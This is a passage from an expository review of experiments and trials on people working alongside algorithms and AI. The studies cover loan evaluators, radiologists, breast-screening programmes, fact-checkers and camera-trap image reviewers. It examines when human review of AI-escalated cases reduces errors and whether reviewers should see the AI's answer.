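The suppliers and the Chinese officers could draw on facts that the model lacked. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested whether people can improve on a model mainly by noticing when its reasoning looks wrong. In their field experiment, loan evaluators first decided each application alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether there was a little or a lot of information about the applicant, and whether the evaluator saw the algorithm's rationale, meaning the main factors behind its recommendation.

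In all four combinations, the final decisions were better than those of either the people or the algorithm alone. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of this line of research, reports that showing the rationale increased the benefit when evaluators had a lot of information but reduced it when they had little. Perhaps evaluators with few facts had too little to check the rationale against.

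The evaluators whom university publicity described as "encouraged" to question the algorithm were only shown its rationale. In ASU News' interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that this barely changed how often they disagreed with it. It did make their overrides more selective, which matters because, as in Meehl's broken-leg cases, overrides help only if most of the reversed recommendations were wrong.

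The evaluators made better decisions when the algorithm's output seemed contradictory, such as a recommendation to refuse someone although most of the highlighted factors pointed towards repayment. They were then more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and more likely to be right when they did. Merely reasoning differently from the algorithm also led to more disagreement, but not to better decisions, and too much disagreement made the results worse. Lu said the gains came from a fairly small number of cases. The evaluators improved mainly by rejecting fewer good borrowers, without approving significantly more who later defaulted.

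An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers found similar conditions for success. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with an Asian microlender and varied the amount of data and whether evaluators saw explanations. The smaller set of data had 12 items, such as income and payment history. The larger one added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and visits to shopping malls. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives these default rates:

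| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| People, before the lender introduced AI | 12.8% |
| People with the larger set of data | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the larger set of data | 5.2% |
| People with the larger set of data, the AI's recommendation and its explanation | 3.1% |

The evaluators didn't improve the AI's decisions when they had only the extra data or only the explanations. With both, they did, even though their own default rate was twice the AI's. People who are worse than an AI usually make its answers worse. Lu and Zhang found that the evaluators connected newly noticed facts with others they had overlooked. The AI also gave a lot of weight to online gaming, which men do more than women, and the evaluators reduced the resulting gender bias when they reconsidered.

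These rates cover only people who got loans, so a stricter evaluator could lower them by turning away good borrowers as well as bad ones. The later experiment, which counted both correct approvals and correct refusals, is better evidence that people can help. Together, the two results qualify Meehl's point that looking at the same facts again rarely improves on a formula. A second look can improve on it if the person sees why the formula gave its answer and has enough data to find the flaw.

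### Thin files and complicated ones

Private information helped most in the slider experiment. It was the only thing that reduced credit risk there, and only for firms with almost no public record. At the Chinese lender, the benefit of private information was smaller than the harm from conflicts of interest. The microloan evaluators seem to have had little private information and relied instead on noticing the algorithm's visible mistakes.

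A person who has information the model lacks must still judge how far to move from the model's answer. The same journal introduction describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which people predicted demand for a product. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. For example, a loan officer who knows that the model already accounts for a lawsuit has less reason to count it again.

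These results suggest that a lender that escalates only some cases should distinguish thin files, which contain few facts, from complicated ones, which contain many that interact, even though a model may be equally unsure about both. The slider helped with thin files, while the Chinese officers did worst with borrowers who had several debts. Another field experiment in the journal introduction fits this pattern. At an American car-parts chain, people's adjustments to an inventory algorithm's forecasts raised profits by 4.9% on average and helped more with parts that had less sales history. However, none of these studies escalated only the hard cases, so people could adjust the easy ones too.

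In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2022) found that a model was much better than loan officers at using a borrower's recorded data, but that officers treated striking entries, such as a sudden jump in cash flow, as red flags and used them to decide where to look for more information. Interviewing borrowers about such entries would use officers' time on something the model can't do.

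Applicants' writing may become a less useful source of information if most of them use language models to help produce it. In an experiment that Lu summarises, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model to help write them. When 15–30% had, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers without a rise in defaults. When 60–75% had, the applications sounded so alike that evaluators put in less effort, became more reluctant to approve loans and made worse decisions.

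The three arrangements also require very different amounts of time. The suppliers averaged more than a thousand customers each, so they can't have investigated many of them anew each month. They probably used what they had already learned from doing business together, which took little extra time. The Chinese lender held a half-hour meeting with every applicant, including those about whom the officer learned nothing new. The microloan evaluators made a full decision before they saw the algorithm's answer and a second one afterward, so the lender saved no human evaluation work.

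## Radiologists working with AI predictions

The microloan evaluators improved on an algorithm when they had plenty of data and could see its reasons. Radiology allows a stricter test of whether people should see an AI's answer at all, because the same doctor can read the same image with and without that answer. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past cases from Stanford University's healthcare system.

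### Chest X-rays with and without help

The researchers showed radiologists chest X-rays in four conditions: alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each of several abnormalities. It used only the image, so radiologists who saw the history had information the AI lacked.

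A patient's history can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

For each abnormality, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories, clouding of the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. Most participants read 60 cases once each, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case, and 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings let the researchers see how a prediction changed the same radiologist's assessment of the same case.

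The correct answers were harder to establish because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors mostly order further tests for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious (the selective-labels problem). The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai to assess every case from the image and the history. They counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with that panel, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake that most radiologists share. The results were similar when the researchers used other definitions of the correct answer or kept only the cases on which the panel's judgment was clear.

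The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. If we pick one patient with an abnormality and one without, the AI gives the higher probability to the patient with the abnormality about 85% of the time. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own assessment would do so 88% of the time, so the radiologists' assessments contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

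Seeing the AI's predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history did help, reducing their average distance from the specialist panel's answers by 4%, or less than one percentage point of probability. But the panel had also seen the history, so the scoring favoured anyone who used it as the panel did.

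The AI's average effect on radiologists' accuracy was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. The losses from mid-range predictions count against a common form of escalation, in which a person receives the cases the AI is unsure about along with its answers.

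### Counting the same evidence twice

To work out why the predictions sometimes made radiologists less accurate, Agarwal and colleagues modeled how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (radiologist's own log odds)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 both to their own evidence and to the AI's, counting as the AI's evidence only what the prediction adds to what they already know. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's a weight of 0.26, about 30% as much.

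The AI's predictions did harm because radiologists treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same X-ray. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, but that mistake alone would not have done harm. A radiologist who made only that mistake would still have benefited from the prediction by adjusting in the right direction, though not far enough.

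For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A cloudy patch appears on the X-rays of 60 of these 100 patients and 90 of the other 900. A radiologist who sees a patch should therefore put the chance of pneumonia at 60 in 150, or 40%. If an AI responds only to the same patch and also gives 40%, its prediction adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 40%.

A radiologist who treated the prediction as new evidence would count the patch twice. The patch is six times as common among patients with pneumonia (60%) as among the others (10%), so seeing it once multiplies the odds by six. Counting it again raises the odds from 60:90 to 360:90, and the probability of pneumonia from 40% to 80%.

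Double counting can also move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a better AI examines the patch more closely. Among patients with a patch, it gives a middling rating to 24 of the 60 with pneumonia and 72 of the 90 without, and a high rating to the rest. Of the 96 patients with a middling rating, 24 have pneumonia, so a radiologist who has seen the patch should lower the estimate from 40% to 25%. But nobody without a patch gets a middling rating, so across all 1,000 patients the rating is three times as common among those with pneumonia (24% against 8%). A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence triples the odds and raises the estimate to 67%. Giving the AI a weight of only 0.26 makes the mistake smaller, but the estimate still rises to 47%.

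The radiologists' estimates fit this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, although correct use of the prediction would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by the expected effect of double counting. In about a quarter of the readings, double counting should move the radiologist in the right direction without going too far, and the AI reduced the distance from the panel's answers by 9.5 percentage points. In the other three-quarters, where double counting could cause an overreaction or a move in the wrong direction, the AI increased the distance by 3 to 4 points. The average effect across all readings was therefore almost zero.

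The researchers inferred the two errors from a statistical model whose details they hadn't registered in advance, so this explanation is less certain than the finding that the AI didn't help on average. Results varied among radiologists, and 48% of them improved with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve. According to a 2026 analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite, those with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

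### The AI or the radiologist, but seldom both

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The calculation uses the experimental results directly and doesn't depend on the model of the two errors.

Having a radiologist read a case with the AI's prediction was seldom the best choice. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, the best choice was to use the AI alone. Its predictions made radiologists more accurate on these cases, but they still did worse than the AI and took just as long as usual. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, and better still without its prediction.

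The share of cases that should go to people depends on the harm from a missed diagnosis. The researchers valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and, based on the radiologists' own choices, treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis. For clouding of the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, people should decide about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Dividing cases this way would lead to fewer costly errors than having radiologists read everything and would save about half their time.

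If radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own evidence, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The reason to have either the radiologist or the AI decide alone is therefore that radiologists make mistakes when combining the two, and training might reduce those mistakes. A short introduction probably isn't enough, because the participants still made them after receiving instructions, 50 example cases with the AI's output and a comprehension test.

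This result supports escalating by confidence, since people were more accurate than the AI on the cases where its confidence was low (h > e). At the American car lender, by contrast, people fell furthest behind the software on the hardest loans. One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists often had a patient history that the AI lacked, while the underwriters worked from much the same facts as the software. The radiologists may also have scored higher because the researchers used a panel of other radiologists to set the correct answers. On an ambiguous image, radiologists may agree with the panel partly because they have had similar training.

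Nobody ran the proposed system. The radiologists read a mix of easy and hard cases, and they might behave differently if they knew they were getting only cases where the AI's predictions were uncertain. Two of the researchers later tested this possibility with fact-checkers. A newer AI might also outperform radiologists on some of the cases where CheXpert's predictions were uncertain.

### Ratings that were wrong on purpose

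Unlike the chest X-ray experiment, which used the AI's own mistakes, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used planted ones to see who would catch them. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

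The last column of the table applies the break-even condition from the opening section. Review reduces error only if the AI is wrong more often than f / (f + k), where k is the value in the third column and f is 100% minus the value in the second.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Review helps if the AI's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
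| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced. Inexperienced radiologists were also more easily led by the AI to rate a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. If an AI is wrong on 5% of cases, review by any of these groups would add errors. On an escalated set where the AI is wrong 35% of the time, only review by the most experienced group would reduce errors. These estimates assume that k and f stay the same as cases get harder, which is unlikely. The table is therefore better evidence for choosing experienced reviewers than for setting any particular threshold.

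Anyone who gives some weight to a usually reliable AI will make more mistakes when it is wrong, so the low scores in the third column don't prove that the radiologists trusted the AI too much. The experiment is compatible with the finding that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted that the study didn't measure how well the radiologists would have done without the AI. Some of the 12 mammograms might have been hard to rate anyway.

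A small study from July 2026 made that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers assessed 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently.

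False alarms from the AI had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Low scores from the AI may have reassured readers about areas they would otherwise have found suspicious. On one healthy mammogram, it had marked areas with scores of only 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. We can't tell from this study whether the AI would help or harm in ordinary screening, because there were so few readers and the cases were chosen to include many AI mistakes.

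### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer. Letting software clear the low-risk mammograms would save radiologists a lot of work. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, comes closest to how companies escalate cases from AI agents to humans.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how the trial applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other, an AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. It classified examinations with scores of 1 to 7 as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

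The AI strategy cut the number of readings from 62,602 to 22,768 and found 228 cancers, compared with 198. It raised the share of women recalled for more tests from 4.8% to 5.5%. That works out at 30 more cancers and about 190 more false alarms. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate still met the trial's standard for being no worse. But the relative increase was almost 15%, and OncoDaily gives the permitted margin as 5%.

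Because every woman went through both strategies, we can separate the effect of clearing low-risk examinations from the effect of helping radiologists with the others. Standard reading found 11 cancers in examinations that the AI cleared, so the AI strategy missed these. The other 187 cancers that standard reading found were among the 11,384 examinations that the AI passed on to radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 228 cancers in those examinations, 41 more than without it.

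AI support helped here, although it hadn't helped on average with the chest X-rays. The AI probably helped radiologists see some cancers they would have missed, because about 13% of recalled women had cancer under both strategies. If the radiologists had only lowered their threshold for recall, we would expect the extra recalls to find cancer less often than the average recall. Some of the gain could still come from recalling more women, as radiologists might if they knew that the software had already removed the low-risk cases. The gain came from ordinary digital mammograms. Detection hardly changed with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles, and nine of the 11 cancers in cleared examinations were in the tomosynthesis group.

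In AITIC, radiologists read all the escalated cases under both strategies, and the trial didn't test letting the AI decide those cases alone. It therefore measures the radiologists' accuracy with and without help, but not whether they were more accurate than the AI. It also can't compare how many cancers each strategy missed altogether, because women got treatment if either strategy found their cancer.

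Clearing low-risk cases might miss a smaller share of cancers than it did in Córdoba, where the AI cleared 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that sending a radiologist only the tomosynthesis examinations that AI rated high-risk could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. This estimate comes from a simulation on past Norwegian examinations, so no radiologist worked under that rule.

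### Screening in which people still read every image

Two larger studies used AI to decide how much attention each mammogram should get, but a radiologist still read every one. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

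*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, and standard screening caught 73.8%. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, but its 12% lower rate could easily be due to chance.

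*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites in which radiologists chose when to use AI. The software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal and rated a small number highly suspicious. If a radiologist cleared a highly suspicious examination, the software showed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again.

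The table compares the three studies. The Swedish figures for cancers found and workload come from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

| | AITIC (Spain) | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the study compared strategies | Both on every woman | Random assignment | Radiologists chose |
| Examinations that no radiologist read | 64% | None | None |
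| Change in cancers found | +15% | +29% | +18% |
| Change in recalls or false alarms | Recalls up 15% | No increase in false positives | Recalls down 2.5%, possibly by chance |
| Change in reading workload | −64% | −44% | Not directly measured |

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM isolates what radiologists add on the cases where the AI is unsure. MASAI changed both the number of readers and the help they got, so its results reflect the combined effect of both changes. In PRAIM, the AI gave radiologists no prediction on the uncertain cases, and some radiologists used the AI software mainly for examinations it had tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which is weaker than assigning examinations at random.

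In PRAIM, radiologists found far fewer cancers per recall when the AI had tagged an examination as normal than when they accepted an AI alert, as the earlier arithmetic about easy cases would predict. In the AI group, they read 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, with about 94 false alarms for each cancer. When they accepted an alert about an examination they had first cleared, they recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers, with fewer than two false alarms for each.

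Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, the AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate 15% lower. But the tag may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a normal-tagged examination and 30 seconds on one without a tag or an alert. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups weren't randomly assigned, but careful reading might have found more than the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group's normal-tagged examinations.

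Radiologists also rejected about half of the alerts they saw. The study's data didn't yet show how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, but longer follow-up should help answer that. More evidence on screening will come from England, where a trial launched in November 2026 is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

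Researchers can measure how much an extra step helps escalated cases by having an AI select the cases and then randomly choosing which ones get that step. A Swedish trial described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this with MRI scans. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, among women with clear mammograms whom the AI rated high-risk, the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in those who got an MRI than in those who did not. A screening programme could test human reading the same way by randomly assigning uncertain mammograms to a radiologist or to the AI alone. The benefit would probably be smaller, because an MRI provides new information about the patient, while another reading uses the same image.

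## Fact-checkers who receive the cases an AI is unsure of

Two of the researchers from the chest X-ray experiment later tested escalation directly, with fact-checkers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues measured how accurate people were with an AI's help, calculated which escalation policy should produce the fewest errors, and tested that policy and four others with 2,000 new participants.

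### The fact-checking task

The participants were American adults from an online panel, not professional fact-checkers. They saw a statement based on Wikipedia, an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for their own estimate. They could use any outside source, earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and learned the right answer after each statement. About 65% of the statements were true, so answering "true" every time would have given 65% accuracy.

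The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, and it had no internet access. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word, rather than by asking how sure it was. They then calibrated these probabilities against the known answers, so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true. The choice of method matters for anyone who routes cases by an agent's stated confidence. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o to state a probability, its accuracy was only 67.5%, compared with 73.3% for the original method.

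### Comparing policies with one curve

An organisation can escalate any range of cases and tell the reviewer anything from nothing to the AI's exact estimate, which leaves far too many policies to test one by one. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the problem to a single curve, V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see an AI estimate of x. The method has four steps:

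1. Show people the AI's estimate on every statement, and record how often they are right at each value of x. In the experiment, 1,501 people classified 30 statements each.
2. Compare V(x) with the AI's own accuracy at the same value. If a calibrated AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, calling it true is right 80% of the time. If it gives 20%, calling it false is right 80% of the time.
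3. Let the AI decide at the values where it is more accurate, and let people decide at the others.
4. To predict what happens if people don't see the AI's estimates, look up V at the average estimate for the cases they receive. For example, people might get statements rated between 40% and 67% and learn only that 57% of them are true. They should then be as accurate as people who see an estimate of 57%.

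Economists call a quantity like V a sufficient statistic because it is all they need to know about people's behaviour to compare the policies. People may be biased, lazy or badly informed, but their measured accuracy already reflects this. The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, not on how the AI's message is worded or which cases are given that probability.

When the AI's estimate was 50%, the AI could do no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. For statements with estimates below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI, although they could have matched it by copying the answer on their screen. The best policy is therefore to let the AI decide those statements and give people the rest, about 45% of the total.

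The shape of the curve determines whether people should see the AI's estimate. People were more accurate at both ends than in the middle, so they lose accuracy if they see only an average. People who know only that 65% of all statements are true should classify 67% of them correctly. If they also know whether a statement belongs to the group in which 24%, 57% or 81% of statements are true, they should classify 73%, 64% and 79% correctly in those groups. Their overall accuracy should then be about 73%.

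Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best policy is to show people the AI's exact estimate for every escalated statement. But they expected this to add only 0.3 percentage points over escalating without it, because the curve is nearly flat between 33% and 69%.

### How the policies performed

In the second stage, each participant classified eight statements under each of five policies. The table also includes the AI's accuracy when it decides every statement. The time is an average over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

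| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see only the average for one of three groups | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
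| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Escalation reduced error even though the reviewers were less accurate than the AI overall, the reverse of the 1,000-case example. Escalating 45% of statements raised accuracy by 1.6 points. By the formula from the opening section, the reviewers' accuracy on those statements was about 3.5 points higher than the AI's would have been.

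That is a small advantage for the work involved. For every 100 statements, people spent about 33 minutes to add 1.6 correct answers, or about 21 minutes per additional correct answer.

Both policies that combined automation with escalation came within 0.2 points of their predicted accuracy. The predictions were based on people who had seen easy and hard statements mixed together, so receiving only uncertain statements doesn't seem to have made people much better or worse at judging them. The galaxy classifiers that Pesenti and colleagues studied did get worse when one class dominated the set they received, but nobody had told them that it would, or whether their answers were right. The fact-checkers got feedback, and their uncertain statements were more evenly balanced, with 57% true.

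The predictions were furthest off for people who decided everything without the AI's estimate. They were right 68.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 67.3%, probably because statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people. This overlap was small, with a correlation between people's estimates and the AI's of only 0.13 to 0.20 when true and false statements were considered separately. Unlike the AI, people could look things up, so they had information it lacked on the statements where its memory failed.

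The best formula for combining the AI's estimate with people's own answers would have been right 75.3% of the time. That is hardly better than the 74.9% from escalation, and the formula would need a person to assess every statement.

### Overconfidence and reduced effort

People might have failed to follow a confident AI because they trusted it too little or because they trusted themselves too much. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers people gave without the AI to estimate how strong people's own evidence was. They then compared the answers people gave with the AI's help to those that would result from correctly combining people's own evidence with the AI's. In a simple version of this analysis, the correct weight for each source is about 1, but people gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6.

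For example, suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false before anyone checks it. The AI's estimate is 80%, which favours "true" by 4 to 1, while a participant's search favours "false" by 2 to 1. Combining these correctly gives odds of 4 to 2 that the statement is true, or a 67% chance. But a weight of 1.6 turns the participant's 2 to 1 into about 3 to 1, and a weight of 0.8 turns the AI's 4 to 1 into about 3 to 1. The two cancel, so the participant ends up at 50%, and slightly stronger evidence from the search would lead them to reject a statement that is probably true.

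Correcting people's overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true, which also suggests overconfidence. Radiologists' main mistake was giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. They didn't plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

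The researchers calculated that exaggerating the AI's estimates, so that people follow them more often, would improve people's accuracy only until they learned what the numbers meant. In this calculation, people saw 100% whenever the real estimate was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or lower. Their accuracy would rise from 73.5% with honest estimates to 74.7% if they took the exaggerated numbers at face value, but would fall to 73.3% once they learned what the numbers meant.

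People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements rated 100% than on those rated 50%. Compared with people who didn't see the AI's estimates, they spent about 7 seconds less on statements rated above 75%, 4 seconds less on those rated below 25%, and only 1 second less on those in between. The quality of their own evidence clearly fell only for statements rated below 25%, where it would have led to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

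People therefore put in less effort mostly on cases that the best policy doesn't send to them. This is a reason not to have people review cases where the AI is confident, but only a weak reason to hide the AI's estimate when it is uncertain.

### The same policy with a stronger AI

Agarwal and colleagues also used the curve to estimate the effect of escalation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement and could see Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

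Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that people would do as well on the statements Sol was unsure about as they did on GPT-4o's. In the experiment, people could search the web but GPT-4o couldn't. Sol can search too, so someone who looks up a statement it was unsure about will often find the same pages it found.

Some of the remaining cases may also have no clear answer. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official label and found 12 of the labels wrong or ambiguous. As an AI improves, such cases could make up more of what it escalates, and a reviewer can't reduce error on a case that has no right answer.

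### What to tell people about a deferred image

The fact-checkers saw only a probability, with no message that the AI had passed the case to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether such a message makes a difference in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. The task was to decide whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten photographs are empty because wind or heat set off the camera, and the animals in the others may be distant or camouflaged. If an AI deferred about 1% of the images to people and decided the rest, the checking would fall from around 300 hours a month to 3.

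The researchers showed 80 deferred images to each of 198 people from an online panel. They chose images so that the AI was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 images with each of four messages and didn't know that the AI had deferred on every image. The last two accuracy figures in the table are calculated from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.

| Message | Example | Accuracy |
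|---|---|---|
| No information about the AI | None | 58.4% |
| Deferral only | "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | "AI model predicts no animal present" | About 57% |
| Deferral and prediction | "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" | About 59% |

People did best when they knew the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. On average, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 3 points, and showing the prediction lowered it by 2.4. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult, but they didn't measure how long people took. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti images took the same test, and both did better when they knew about the deferral.

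The results also show a large selection effect. Individual volunteers on the original project were right about 96% of the time across all kinds of image. Some of the gap between their accuracy and the panel's may have other causes, since the panel members may have been less skilled and the researchers included extra images that the AI had got wrong.

### Why the prediction did harm

When people saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on images the AI had classified correctly and fell by 8.7 points on images it had misclassified. Bondi and colleagues attribute this difference to how often people would have agreed with the AI anyway. Without any message, people gave the same answer as the AI on about 70% of the images it got right and 45% of those it got wrong. A correct prediction could therefore help on only the other 30% of images, while a wrong one could mislead people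 on the other 55%. People were also more likely to follow the AI when they were unsure.

By these figures, showing the prediction would help only if the AI were right on more than about 63% of the deferred images (8.7 divided by 13.8). It was right on 50% of those used in the experiment, by design, but on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. If people reacted the same way across that full set, showing the predictions would lower their accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

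The 50% design also exaggerates people's advantage over the AI. In the experiment, people who knew about the deferral beat the AI by 12 points, but their lead would probably be only a few points on the real mix of deferred images.

### Whether to show the reviewer the AI's answer

The two experiments' results conflict less than their recommendations do. In both, people did better than the AI on uncertain cases, and seeing the AI's answer on those cases did not clearly help in either. Agarwal and colleagues recommend full disclosure, but it added only 0.2 points for escalated statements, which could easily be due to chance. The results do conflict in one way, because seeing the AI's answer did some harm with the photographs but none in fact-checking.

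The form of the AI's answer may explain part of this. A fact-checker who sees an estimate of 52% can tell that the AI has almost no idea, but "predicts no animal present" reads the same whether the AI is nearly certain or guessing. The camera-trap participants also had good reason to trust the AI, which had been right on nine of their ten practice images.

Another difference is that fact-checkers could search for evidence the AI lacked, while people looking at photographs had only the image the AI had already analysed. If an animal is too well hidden for the AI, it may be too well hidden for a person, and the AI's wrong answer then confirms the person's mistake. The available evidence may matter more than the form of the answer, because radiologists reading chest X-rays were shown probabilities, and mid-range ones still made them less accurate. But no experiment has varied the form of the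 answer and the available evidence separately, so both explanations are tentative.

On this reading, an employer can safely show an agent's doubts about an expense claim to a clerk who will phone the traveller. If the clerk will only reread the receipt the agent read, it is probably better to say that the agent was unsure without giving its answer.

However, a deferral message can have side effects, as it did in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, where clinicians treated patients with breathing problems. For conditions where the AI's predictions were mostly wrong, the clinicians' decisions were right 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw those predictions, and 55% when they instead saw the message "the model defers to you". The message didn't raise accuracy above the level without AI, although it had done so with the photographs.

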